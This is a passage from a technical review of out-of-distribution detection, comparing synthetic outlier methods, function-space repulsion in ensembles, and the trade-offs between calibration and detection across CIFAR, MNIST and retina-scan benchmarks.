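The 800 classes are closely related to the 200 familiar ones, and they reduced the misses on near inputs by 11 points. They did not reduce the misses on far inputs, although the AUROC rose a little. Mixing the outliers barely changed the result on near inputs but reduced the misses on far inputs by 6 points.

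The mixing method, called diverseMix, blends two outlier images x₁ and x₂ into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂. A blend of a teapot and a tractor belongs to neither class, so blending creates new kinds of outlier without new data. The method tends to give more weight to whichever image the model still scores as more familiar. On CIFAR-100, ordinary blending reduced the share of missed inputs from 16.3% to 12.6%, and the extra weighting reduced it to 8.5%. The gain from ordinary blending supports the case for variety. The further gain from weighting is more ambiguous, because weighting favours outliers that the model confuses with familiar images, and these are in a sense close to the familiar images. Adding noise to half of the outliers gave 19.9%, slightly worse than leaving them alone, so changing the pixels without changing what the pictures show didn't help.

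Variety in the pixels can matter more when the samples start as training images. Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an extra class for outliers and compared ways of making the outliers. Gaussian noise gave an average AUROC of 93.2%. A mixture of corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and compression errors, gave 99.4%. Their own method, which pastes part of one image into an image of another class and then corrupts the result, gave 99.5%.

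The gap between one corruption and many is large, but Hebbalaguppe and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute it to diversity, as they measure it. The most diverse of their three recipes did best, but the least diverse, pasting alone, had a higher AUROC than corruption alone (98.6% compared with 97.4%). The order of these two was reversed on another measure, and three recipes are too few to settle the matter. Mild corruption, such as faint noise, also leaves the label valid, so the model may learn to reject images it could have classified.

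Recent work on text points more towards closeness. Abbas and colleagues compared outliers written by a language model with real examples from each test dataset's own source, which they call the ideal setting. On far OOD text, such as mathematics and programming problems, both gave an AUROC of practically 100%. The near OOD results were different:

| Familiar text | Near OOD text | Best score without outliers | Written outliers | Real outliers |
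|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Film reviews | 82.3% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen, statements about social groups | 68.7% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Answers about unethical behaviour | Two other harm categories | 72.0% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| Answers about unethical behaviour | Two further harm categories | 59.0% | 74.4% | 86.4% |

In the last two rows, the familiar and novel texts come from the same dataset and differ only in the type of harm. The written outliers were much better than none but fell 10 and 12 points short of real ones. So the quality of the outliers seems to matter most when novel inputs are hard to tell from familiar ones. Training with almost any reasonable outliers is enough to detect a mathematics problem among online comments.

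In street scenes, matching the setting may matter more than matching the objects. Ilyas and colleagues trained detectors on images with painted-in objects and tested them on three collections of real images. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. One detector reached 85.1% on RoadObstacle and 55.8% on Fishyscapes, which both show small objects on the road from a driver's viewpoint, as do many of the artificial scenes. It reached 37.3% on RoadAnomaly. Those images come from the web and include other viewpoints and groups of objects, such as a flock of sheep, whereas the training images had at most three inserted objects.

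RoadAnomaly is probably harder for any detector, so part of the gap is unrelated to the samples. A fairer comparison is with the best earlier method, which was not trained on the inserted objects. The gain over that method was 22 points on Fishyscapes, 8 on RoadObstacle and 4 on RoadAnomaly, so the collection least similar to the samples still benefited least. Ilyas and colleagues also report that the accuracy of the inserted objects' labels and outlines affected the detectors more than how many objects there were or what they showed.

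### Samples and tests from the same source

Many of the best results in this field come from tests that resemble the training samples more than real novel inputs would. In Steger and colleagues' transfer table, five of the 30 entries use the training part of a dataset for repulsion and its test part for detection, or use the same noise generator for both. Repulsion raised the AUROC by an average of 3.7 points in these five entries, but lowered it by an average of 0.3 points in the other 25, which are the only entries that provide evidence about unknown kinds of image.

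Other forms of leakage are less obvious. In Yao and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, one of the two near OOD sets, SSB-hard, comes from a larger version of ImageNet, so it shares a source with the 800 outlier classes. This may explain some of the improvement on near inputs. The other set, NINCO, would be a better test, but the published figures combine the two.

Image processing can also reveal which inputs are out-of-distribution. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, diverseMix reached an AUROC of 99.9% on a collection of scenes shrunk to CIFAR size, 98.6% on crops from the same collection, and 95.0% on Places365. All three sets contain similar scenes, so image preparation probably explains part of the difference. The training outliers were also shrunken photographs, and the classifier may have learned to detect traces of shrinking.

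In the text experiments, the classifier's accuracy on familiar text differs between test sets. This suggests that Abbas and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each test, with outliers written for that test. If so, the prompts given to the language model already contained a good guess about the novel inputs. A deployed classifier would need a single set of outliers for everything it might meet.

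Shared classes distort results in the other direction, because a good detector is penalised for recognising familiar objects that are labelled as novel. Yao and colleagues knew that some of their ImageNet outliers belonged to CIFAR classes. They cropped the images at random so that fewer would show the familiar object, but didn't remove the classes.

Steger and colleagues' main experiment on Dirty-MNIST avoided the most direct leakage by using EMNIST for repulsion and testing on Japanese characters, clothing and Omniglot. The AUROC for distinguishing these test images from ambiguous digits rose from 96.2% to 99.5%. But all four collections consist of small greyscale images, so the repulsion samples resembled the test images more than borrowed photographs would resemble images from a new sensor.

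Leakage can also enter if researchers choose the samples after seeing the transfer table. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the table shows that CIFAR-100 samples raised the AUROC on other kinds of input by an average of 2.6 points, compared with only 1.1 for TinyImageNet. Without those results, TinyImageNet would have seemed just as sensible a choice, since it has twice as many classes of everyday objects as CIFAR-100. In a fair test, researchers would choose the samples before learning which novel inputs the detector will face.

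## Why can calibration improve while detection gets worse?

Artificial samples that improve an ensemble's calibration can make its detection much worse, and the samples that help detection most can worsen calibration. This can happen because ECE is measured only on familiar classes, in both clean and corrupted images, while AUROC depends only on how the ensemble ranks novel inputs against familiar ones. An ensemble that is far too confident on every input can therefore still have a high AUROC.

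In a made-up example, half of the familiar test images are easy and half are hard. An ensemble correctly classifies 90% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones. The novel images fall into two equal groups, A and B. The table gives the ensemble's confidence with three different sets of members, all equally accurate. The detector treats low confidence as a sign of novelty.

| | Accuracy | Near-identical members | Varied members | Members that vary mostly on familiar images |
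|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 90% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Familiar, hard | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Novel, group A | – | 94% | 80% | 92% |
| Novel, group B | – | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| ECE | | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC | | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Near-identical members are overconfident by 8 points on easy images and 20 points on hard ones. Suppose the members start to disagree more, so that on a hard image one gives the top class 90% and the other 50%. Their average is 70%, which matches the accuracy, and a similar change on easy images brings the ECE down to zero. Confidence also falls on the novel images, but the four groups stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the members instead disagree mostly on familiar images, the ECE is still zero, but a novel image usually gets higher confidence than a familiar one.

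### Averaging lowers confidence

Disagreement about the answer lowers confidence further. If one member gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives them 20% and 80%, the members' average confidence is 85%, but the averaged prediction gives "cat" only 55%. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually a little higher than theirs.

Whether averaging improves calibration depends on how well calibrated the members already are. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that averaging typically harms calibration when the individual networks are already calibrated or underconfident. According to *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021), an ensemble of calibrated members is itself underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes this underconfidence in El Niño prediction ensembles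 whose individual networks were well calibrated.

Smerkous and colleagues seem to have found the same effect on TinyImageNet. When they increased the ensemble with feature repulsion from two members to five, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.1% and the AUROC on house numbers rose from 89.9% to 92.7%, but the ECE also rose, from 5.2% to 9.8%. The ensemble was more likely underconfident than overconfident, because higher accuracy should have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident ensemble, unless confidence rose even faster.

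Temperature scaling is a common remedy for miscalibration. It divides the logits by a number T before turning them into probabilities, so a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* reports clear benefits from choosing T for the whole ensemble instead of for each member. With some labelled familiar data, adjusting T can correct much of the miscalibration on such data, usually with little effect on how inputs rank. A detector that ranks novel images as familiar has no such easy fix, so a small improvement in ECE does not make up for a large drop in AUROC.

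### Calibration with different repulsion samples

Steger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show trade-offs between calibration and detection in both directions. The table covers ten linear heads on a frozen Wide-ResNet-28-10, with the best ECE at the top. Patches-16 and Patches-32 are two settings for shuffling image patches.

| Repulsion samples | ECE | NLL | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, house numbers |
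|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches-16 | 0.62% | 0.143 | 82.1% | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Patches-32 | 0.66% | 0.140 | 86.5% | 86.4% | 91.1% |
| None | 0.97% | 0.136 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 1.58% | 0.158 | 89.5% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Textures | 1.97% | 0.159 | 89.5% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.69% | 0.173 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.3% |

From each row to the next, the ECE gets worse and the AUROC on house numbers gets better. Patches-16 lowered the ECE by only about a third of a percentage point, but it also lowered the AUROC by almost 8 points on CIFAR-100 and almost 15 on house numbers. This trade-off doesn't always hold, because repulsion on the CIFAR-10 training images made both calibration and detection much worse.

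The patches didn't even clearly improve predictions on familiar images, since the NLL rose while the ECE fell. This can happen because the NLL is also lower when a classifier is more confident on easy images than on hard ones. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time. If its confidence is always 90%, its ECE is zero and its NLL is 0.325. Now suppose it is always right on the easy half of the images, with 99% confidence, and right 80% of the time on the hard half, with 79% confidence. Its ECE is then 1%, but its NLL is only 0.255.

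One mechanism could explain the ECE at both ends of the table. If the heads were slightly overconfident without repulsion, a little extra disagreement on familiar images would correct them, but a lot would make them underconfident. Patches may have added a little disagreement and CIFAR-100 photographs a lot. Comparing average confidence with accuracy for each row would test this, because the ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

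Results from other base networks fit the idea. When the repulsion samples came from TinyImageNet, the ECE fell on the three networks where it had been about 2% and rose on the one where it had been below 1%. Detection of Places365 scenes improved on all four, though only slightly on two.

| Base network | ECE, no repulsion | ECE, repulsion | AUROC, no repulsion | AUROC, repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
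| ResNet-18 | 1.84% | 1.14% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.97% | 1.62% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.26% | 1.49% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 2.16% | 1.46% | 89.8% | 91.8% |

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues saw something similar without artificial samples. They compared heads whose weights they had forced apart with heads trained under a penalty on correlations between the heads' internal activations. On a ResNet-18, the activation penalty gave a lower ECE (0.8% instead of 4.4%), but on a Wide-ResNet-28-10 it gave a slightly higher one (3.4% instead of 2.9%). Its AUROC on house numbers was about 2 points higher on both networks. A method's effect on ECE therefore seems to depend partly on how well calibrated the ensemble already was.

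### The same test on CIFAR-100

When Steger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, patches no longer traded detection for calibration:

| Ensemble | ECE | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, Places365 | AUROC, Textures | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no repulsion | 3.64% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Heads, Patches-32 | 3.63% | 81.5% | 77.0% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Heads, Patches-16 | 3.68% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
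| Five full networks, no repulsion | 1.73% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 83.9% | 82.3% |

The patches left the ECE practically unchanged. Patches-16 improved detection of scenes as well as textures, but slightly worsened detection of TinyImageNet images, the nearest to the training data. Borrowed images still worsened calibration, with an ECE of 4.05% for TinyImageNet samples and 4.55% for textures. Both improved detection of house numbers by more than 8 points, which outweighs the small loss in calibration.

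An ensemble of five full networks had less than half the ECE of the heads without repulsion, but it was worse at detecting all four kinds of novel input. Better calibration can therefore accompany weaker detection even when the members are not trained to disagree.

Single networks show the same separation. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detection scores on 56 versions of one network trained on ImageNet. The network's highest class probability distinguished correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 84.8%. It distinguished novel images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. GRAM, a score based on statistics of the network's internal features, was no better than chance at finding mistakes (50.0%), but it distinguished novel images from both correctly classified and misclassified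 familiar ones with an AUROC of 89.7%. *VOLTA* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrated networks, reports a trade-off like the one in Steger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table. Two competing methods detected CIFAR-100 images better than VOLTA's own method, with AUROCs of 84.2% and 86.1% against 80.2%, but were considerably worse calibrated.

### Confidence on corrupted images

An ensemble can also become better calibrated on corrupted images and worse on clean ones. Suppose it has 96% confidence and 94% accuracy on clean images, and 71% confidence and 54% accuracy on heavily corrupted ones. Lowering its confidence by 5 points on both widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 2 points to 3 on clean images, and narrows it from 17 to 12 on corrupted ones. The ADP penalty, which acts on training images, had almost exactly this effect in Mehrtens and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

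The paper's own penalty, Sample Diversity, which pushes the members' logits apart on noise images, worked differently. With five full networks, it raised accuracy on the most corrupted images from 54.3% to 57.9% and lowered the ECE from 17.0% to 13.4%. Both changes are 3.6 points, so if the ensemble was overconfident throughout, its average confidence hardly changed and the ECE fell because it was right more often. The same was true of a TreeNet, an ensemble whose members share their early layers, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points and the ECE fell by 2.1. With BatchEnsemble, the ECE fell by 11 points while accuracy rose by only 3.3, so the penalty must have lowered confidence too. On clean images, the full networks' ECE was practically unchanged.

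Mehrtens and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to the test images' labels before measuring ECE, so the differences between methods might not be the same in a deployed system. The accuracy gain is more reliable because temperature scaling never changes the top class.

Noise may help here because several of the 19 corruption types add noise to the image. When TinyImageNet photographs replaced the noise samples in the TreeNet, accuracy was 52.0% and the ECE 23.4%, practically the same as without any penalty. Mehrtens and colleagues instead suspect that noise works better because noise images are new every time, while TinyImageNet is a limited pool. Although noise was the better choice for corrupted images, it usually made detection of inputs other than noise worse in Steger and colleagues' experiments.

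On CIFAR-100, the three measures changed independently. In this table, the novel inputs are TinyImageNet images and the score is the confidence of the averaged prediction.

| Ensemble | Penalty | ECE, clean | ECE, most corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full networks | None | 5.5% | 5.8% | 79.8% |
| Full networks | ADP | 12.8% | 3.2% | 80.4% |
| Full networks | Sample Diversity | 5.3% | 5.3% | 91.9% |
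| TreeNet | None | 3.6% | 7.5% | 79.9% |
| TreeNet | ADP | 10.6% | 2.0% | 69.5% |
| TreeNet | Sample Diversity | 3.4% | 8.2% | 87.7% |

With the TreeNet, ADP gave by far the best calibration on corrupted images but the worst calibration on clean ones and the worst detection. Sample Diversity improved detection but slightly worsened calibration on corrupted images. Its AUROC with the TreeNet had a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs, so the detection gain there is uncertain.

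The test may also have been unusually easy. Mehrtens and colleagues' five small networks, trained on CIFAR-10, detected TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 98.0%. Steger and colleagues' five much larger networks, trained on the same dataset, reached 90.6%. Such a large gap is more likely to come from differences in how the two groups prepared the images than from differences in how they scored uncertainty.

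Steger and colleagues also tested their heads on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, repulsion improved the heads' calibration and brought it close to that of five full networks. On CIFAR-100-C, calibration was about as good without repulsion. Steger and colleagues suggest that corruption can activate features unrelated to the correct class, and that repulsion reduces the heads' reliance on these features. A general drop in confidence would also improve calibration on corrupted images, so the improvement doesn't by itself confirm this explanation.

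### Calibration with drawn patterns and broken images

Smerkous and colleagues' artificial outliers improved detection in every experiment, but their effect on the ECE varied:

| Training data | Plain ensemble | Feature repulsion on training images | Feature repulsion with artificial outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
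| TinyImageNet | 8.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% |

Adding the outliers to feature repulsion lowered the ECE on Dirty-MNIST and TinyImageNet, left it unchanged on CIFAR-10 and raised it slightly on CIFAR-100. The resulting ECE was higher than the plain ensemble's on Dirty-MNIST and lower on the other three datasets. Only the Dirty-MNIST results have error bars, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

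The best-calibrated ensemble on TinyImageNet used no outliers. It combined the same feature repulsion with SVGD's sharing of gradients between members and had an ECE of 3.7%, less than half that of the ensemble with outliers. But it was much worse at detecting textures, with an AUROC of 70.8% compared with 90.9% for the ensemble with outliers.

### Entropy or mutual information?

Detection results also depend on the choice of uncertainty score. Predictive entropy is high for both ambiguous digits and novel images, which makes the two hard to tell apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that can expose this problem. Half of its images are ordinary MNIST digits, and half are ambiguous digits made with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. Combining the codes of two digits gives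 an image that resembles both.

Ideally, according to *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), clean digits score low on both mutual information and the members' average entropy, ambiguous digits score high only on average entropy, and novel images score high only on mutual information.

Steger and colleagues measured how well a ResNet-18 with linear heads separates clean digits, ambiguous digits and novel images. They used the ensemble members' average entropy to tell clean from ambiguous digits, and mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, to detect novel images. A single network has no such disagreement to measure, so they used its entropy for both tasks.

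| Model and repulsion samples | ECE | Clean vs ambiguous | Clean vs novel | Ambiguous vs novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.82% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 76.1% |
| Five full networks, none | 5.01% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 93.9% |
| Heads, none | 1.00% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| Heads, EMNIST | 1.18% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Heads, Patches-16 | 1.03% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Heads, Patches-8 | 1.02% | 96.6% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
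| Heads, Patches-4 | 1.05% | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

With ambiguous digits in the familiar data, the single network did badly and repulsion removed most of the remaining errors. If the familiar data had included only clean digits, the single network would have looked like a good detector and repulsion would have looked useless. In this test, patches improved detection and barely affected the ECE, unlike on CIFAR-10.

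With another base network, VGG-16, the effect of repulsion on EMNIST depended on which familiar digits were compared with the novel images. Repulsion raised the AUROC for ambiguous digits from 92.0% to 95.5% but lowered it for clean digits from 98.9% to 96.5%. The digits in EMNIST may have trained the heads to disagree about clean digits too.

The size of an improvement can also depend on the uncertainty score. On Dirty-MNIST, Smerkous and colleagues' feature repulsion with outliers raised the AUROC by 14 points with predictive entropy, from 86.1% to almost 100%, but by less than 4 points with mutual information. Much of the larger gain came from the plain ensemble's low AUROC with entropy.

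They also trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of the ensemble members. Adding feature repulsion and outliers raised its AUROC for detecting novel inputs from 46.4% to 98.1% with entropy, but only from 64.9% to 77.5% with mutual information, which measures disagreement among members. The entropy term in the loss probably explains much of the difference, because members can satisfy it without disagreeing.

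## Where does the approximation become fragile?

In theory, function-space repulsion compares infinitely many members on every possible input, but in practice it usually compares five or ten members on about a hundred images at a time. The members may also share features from a network trained only on the familiar classes, and practitioners have to choose the repulsion strength without knowing what the novel inputs will be. Each of these approximations can fail independently of the others.

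### The guarantee stops at the samples

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved what repulsion on a sample of inputs can achieve. At each step, their method draws a batch x from a distribution μ. Part of the batch comes from the training data and the rest from elsewhere. In the ideal case, training ends with

q(f(x)) = p(f(x) | D) for almost every batch x from μ

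where q(f(x)) is the distribution of the members' predictions on the batch and p(f(x) | D) is the one that the Bayesian posterior would give. The ideal case requires infinitely many members, infinitely small steps and batches that always contain the whole training set. Even then, the result covers only batches that μ can produce. If μ never produces a house number, two ensembles can both satisfy the equation perfectly, although one disagrees about house numbers and the other doesn't.

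A distribution that can produce every possible image gets round this condition only formally, because what matters in practice is the inputs used in training, and these are very few of the possible ones. For test inputs from the same source as the training data, Wang and colleagues suggest using training inputs with added Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the guarantee formally extends to all images. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, it typically changes the image's average brightness by only about 0.002. A change of 0.1 would be 55 standard deviations out, so no training run would ever include a copy of a photograph that was brighter by even that much.

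Wang and colleagues suggest basing the samples on unlabelled inputs from the new setting, if these are available. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, could collect scans before any doctor has diagnosed them. But most of these scans would show familiar conditions, and pushing members apart on them could cause the same conflict as repulsion on the training data.

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem with a related method in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They train a single network whose weights follow a probability distribution, and penalise it for departing from a prior that is very uncertain away from the training data. The exact penalty is the largest KL divergence between the network's predictions and the prior's over all finite sets of inputs. Searching every set is impossible, so they take the largest value among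 a few randomly drawn sets, whose members they call context points.

Rudner and colleagues call this estimate "crude". A search over a few sets can miss the places where the network is most overconfident. If the divergence is 50 on one set in a thousand and 1 on the rest, a step that tries ten sets misses the large value about 99% of the time.

They compared two sources of context points. The first was single-colour images, with the colour taken from random training pixels. The second was a related dataset, with Japanese characters used for a network trained on clothing and CIFAR-100 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

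| Training data | Novel inputs | Ordinary network | Single-colour context | Related dataset as context | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 87.0 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 89.2 |
| Clothing | Letters in many fonts | 74.9 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |

Single-colour images produced most of the gain on clothing images but almost none on CIFAR-10, so success on small greyscale pictures is weak evidence that the method will work on photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiment may not have been a fair test, though, because the paper gives contradictory proportions of single-colour images and training images among the context points.

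Uncertainty scores can fail when the source of the images changes. Rudner and colleagues tested networks trained on American retina scans on scans from India, which came from cheaper but more modern devices. The network refers its most uncertain scans to a doctor and diagnoses the rest, so its diagnoses should improve as it refers more. As referrals increased from none to 70% of the scans, its AUROC for recognising sight-threatening disease rose from 88.5% to 94.3% on American scans but fell from 94.1% to 77.2% on Indian scans. A deep ensemble's AUROC on the Indian scans fell further, from 94.2% to 67.4%. The accuracy of Rudner and colleagues' method on the Indian scans still rose from 87.6% to 89.8%, so its uncertainty scores identified some mistakes.

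### A handful of members

The convergence proofs need infinitely many members, but Steger and colleagues describe five to ten as typical. An ensemble that small can easily miss a minority prediction. Suppose 80% of the networks that fit the training data would classify a novel image as a cat, and 20% as a dog. Five networks drawn at random would all classify it as a cat 33% of the time, compared with 11% for ten networks and 0.1% for thirty.

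Repulsion can make a small ensemble include the minority answer, but the ensemble's disagreement then no longer estimates how common that answer is in the posterior. If every network is certain of its own answer, an 80–20 split in the posterior gives a mutual information of 0.50 nats, while five repelled members that split three to two give 0.67. The disagreement may still be a good warning sign.

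In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) studied what repulsion does when an ensemble has few members. Their method adds to ordinary training both random noise and a repulsion between the members' weights. They prove that the members converge to a unique best distribution as both their number and the training time go to infinity, but give no convergence rate.

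On eight regression datasets, an ordinary deep ensemble had the lowest NLL on three, a version with noise alone on three, and a version with noise and repulsion on two. Wild and colleagues explain the lack of a clear winner with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. They trained 20 members on it with each method, and 16 of the 20 ended up in a minimum of their own. Neither noise nor repulsion moved the members much, so the starting points largely determined the result. Repulsion that fades with distance has little effect on members that are already far apart.

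This is a serious objection to repelling weights, but less so to repelling outputs, because members in different minima can still compute nearly the same function. Steger and colleagues accept that random starts are enough to keep a few members out of the same minimum, but argue that repulsion should steer them towards different functions.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They fitted a toy regression problem with networks of 5 to 100 hidden units per layer. Weight-space repulsion gave accurate uncertainty estimates in the narrowest networks, but its estimates got worse as the networks got wider, until all the ensemble members computed the same function. Function-space repulsion gave stable results at every width.

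Linear heads also limit disagreement, whatever samples are used. For each class, the weights of ten heads can differ along at most nine directions, so across ten classes they can differ along at most 90. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, leaving at least 422 directions in which changing the features shifts every head's scores equally and creates no disagreement. The effect may be small, since real images probably vary little along most of these directions. Adding heads would reduce it, and each extra CIFAR-10 head on a ResNet-18 adds only 5,130 parameters.

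### Members that learn to recognise the noise

Repulsion rewards members for disagreeing on the artificial samples, and the easiest way to do so may be to detect that an image is artificial. In uniform static, neighbouring pixel values differ by a third on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In photographs they usually differ much less. A CIFAR image has almost 3,000 pairs of horizontal neighbours, so their average difference distinguishes static from photographs almost without error. Members could satisfy the repulsion term by disagreeing only when this average is near a third, without becoming any less certain about house numbers.

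Dan Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar failure when they introduced outlier exposure for single networks in 2018. Adding Gaussian noise to training images didn't teach a network to recognise other kinds of outlier when the familiar data were complex. A single network has no members to push apart, so the failure doesn't depend on repulsion.

Steger and colleagues' transfer tests fit this explanation. Repulsion on noise raised the AUROC for detecting noise to 100% on all four of their CIFAR-10 base networks. For other kinds of novel input, the AUROC fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of base network and input type, with an average drop of 2.6 points across all 20. The base networks were frozen, so the heads must have detected noise using features that were already there. Drawing fresh noise at every step prevents members from memorising individual images, but the statistics of the noise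 stay the same.

Mixing several kinds of samples is an obvious remedy, but a single Gaussian kernel can undermine it. For two members and a kernel of width 1, the push on output j is

Δⱼ · k / (1 + k), with k = exp(−½ Σ Δⱼ²)

where Δⱼ is the difference between the members at that output. The push is strongest where the members already differ most. If they differ by 0.1 on one score for a photograph, and that is the only output in the batch, the push is 0.05. If the batch also contains a score for static on which they differ by 3, the push on the photograph drops to 0.001, because the kernel already treats the members as dissimilar. Easy samples can therefore use up the repulsion that harder ones need. A separate kernel for each kind of sample would avoid this.

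### Features that hide what is new

Linear heads can't disagree about a difference that their base network doesn't represent. Steger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells the digit 0 from the digit 1 by detecting a straight line. A 7 also contains a straight line, so its features may look like those of a 1, a problem called feature collapse.

They tested how much the base network matters by training heads on Dirty-MNIST and measuring how well mutual information separated ambiguous digits from four kinds of novel image: EMNIST, Japanese characters, clothing and Omniglot. They also used each of these four datasets in turn as the source of repulsion samples. The table averages their AUROC figures, in per cent. Matched samples come from the same dataset as the novel test images, and unmatched samples from one of the other three.

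| Base network | Features | No repulsion | Unmatched samples | Matched samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 94.6 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 98.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 99.5 |

Matched samples made up for much of the older networks' weakness, but matching requires knowing the novel inputs in advance. With unmatched samples, the ResNet-18 was almost 5 points better than the VGG-16. The number of features can't explain this gap, because both networks have 512.

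Feature collapse is easiest to see in LeNet's results on EMNIST. Even with samples from EMNIST itself, LeNet's heads reached only 87.1%, compared with 96.2% for VGG-16 and 98.1% for the ResNet-18. The base network also affected whether samples helped. EMNIST samples raised the AUROC on Omniglot from 97.0% to 99.9% with the ResNet-18, but lowered it from 94.4% to 91.5% with VGG-16. These networks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feature collapse caused all the gaps.

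Two features of the ResNet-18 are meant to prevent collapse. Its residual connections add a block's input to its output, giving x + g(x), and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, two inputs at distance d leave the block at least (1 − L)d apart. With L = 0.5 in each block, at least a sixteenth of the original distance remains after four blocks. If L is 1 or more, this lower bound is zero or negative, so it no longer rules out collapse.

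On CIFAR-10, Steger and colleagues tried limits of 3 and 7 for each layer, both too loose for that guarantee. With CIFAR-100 images as the repulsion samples, neither limit moved the AUROC more than half a point from its value without spectral normalisation on any of the five kinds of real image. They conclude that residual connections alone are often enough, which would make the method suitable for many existing networks.

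Data augmentation methods such as CutMix, which combines parts of two training images, may also help. Steger and colleagues argue that joining the top of a 0 to the bottom of a 1 can produce something like a 7, which would force the classifier to learn more than the straight line. Training the whole network with repulsion, as Smerkous and colleagues did, also lets the features change, but it loses most of the efficiency of linear heads.

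### Larger networks may disagree less

Ensembles of complete networks can also lose their disagreement as the networks grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement, can collapse this way, both in small networks that he made wider and in large vision models. He suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and that two such averages resemble each other more than two small networks do.

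Suppose that half of all small networks are certain that a novel image is a cat and the other half are certain that it is a dog. A large ensemble of these networks has a predictive entropy and a mutual information of 0.693 each, since all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between members. If each member is instead the average of 25 such networks, most members give "cat" a probability between 40% and 60%. The predictive entropy is still 0.693, but the mutual information is only about 0.02. Nearly all the uncertainty is now within the members' individual predictions, where it looks like the aleatoric uncertainty of an ambiguous digit.

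Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into diverse smaller ones. Repulsion might also help, because it acts on a member's final output and could push all of its parts in the same direction. If Kirsch's explanation is right, results from small networks may overstate how much an ensemble of large networks disagrees without splitting or repulsion.

### Settings without a test to choose them by

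The usual settings, which include the strength of the repulsion, the width of the kernel and the batch size, interact. Suppose two members differ by 0.1 at each of ten outputs per image. The total distance between them is 1.8 on a batch of 32 images and 3.6 on a batch of 128. With a kernel of fixed width 1, quadrupling the batch therefore reduces the repulsion from 0.30 to 0.006, a factor of about fifty. Wang and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the width from the median distance between members. In this example, the repulsion would then only halve, from 0.26 to 0.13.

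Smerkous and colleagues' feature repulsion is also sensitive to the exponent s in the hyperspherical energy. Changing s from 1 to 2 doubles the repulsion between networks at an angle of 1 radian, but multiplies it by 20 at 0.1 radians. Adjusting the overall strength can't correct for this, because the right correction depends on how similar the networks are. Users must also choose how to weight the different layers.

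Without real novel inputs, researchers can choose settings by performance on familiar data. Rudner and colleagues used the likelihood of held-out training data to choose several settings, including the source of context points. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, CIFAR-100 gave better calibration and detection than single-colour images, so performance on familiar data correctly indicated the better source.

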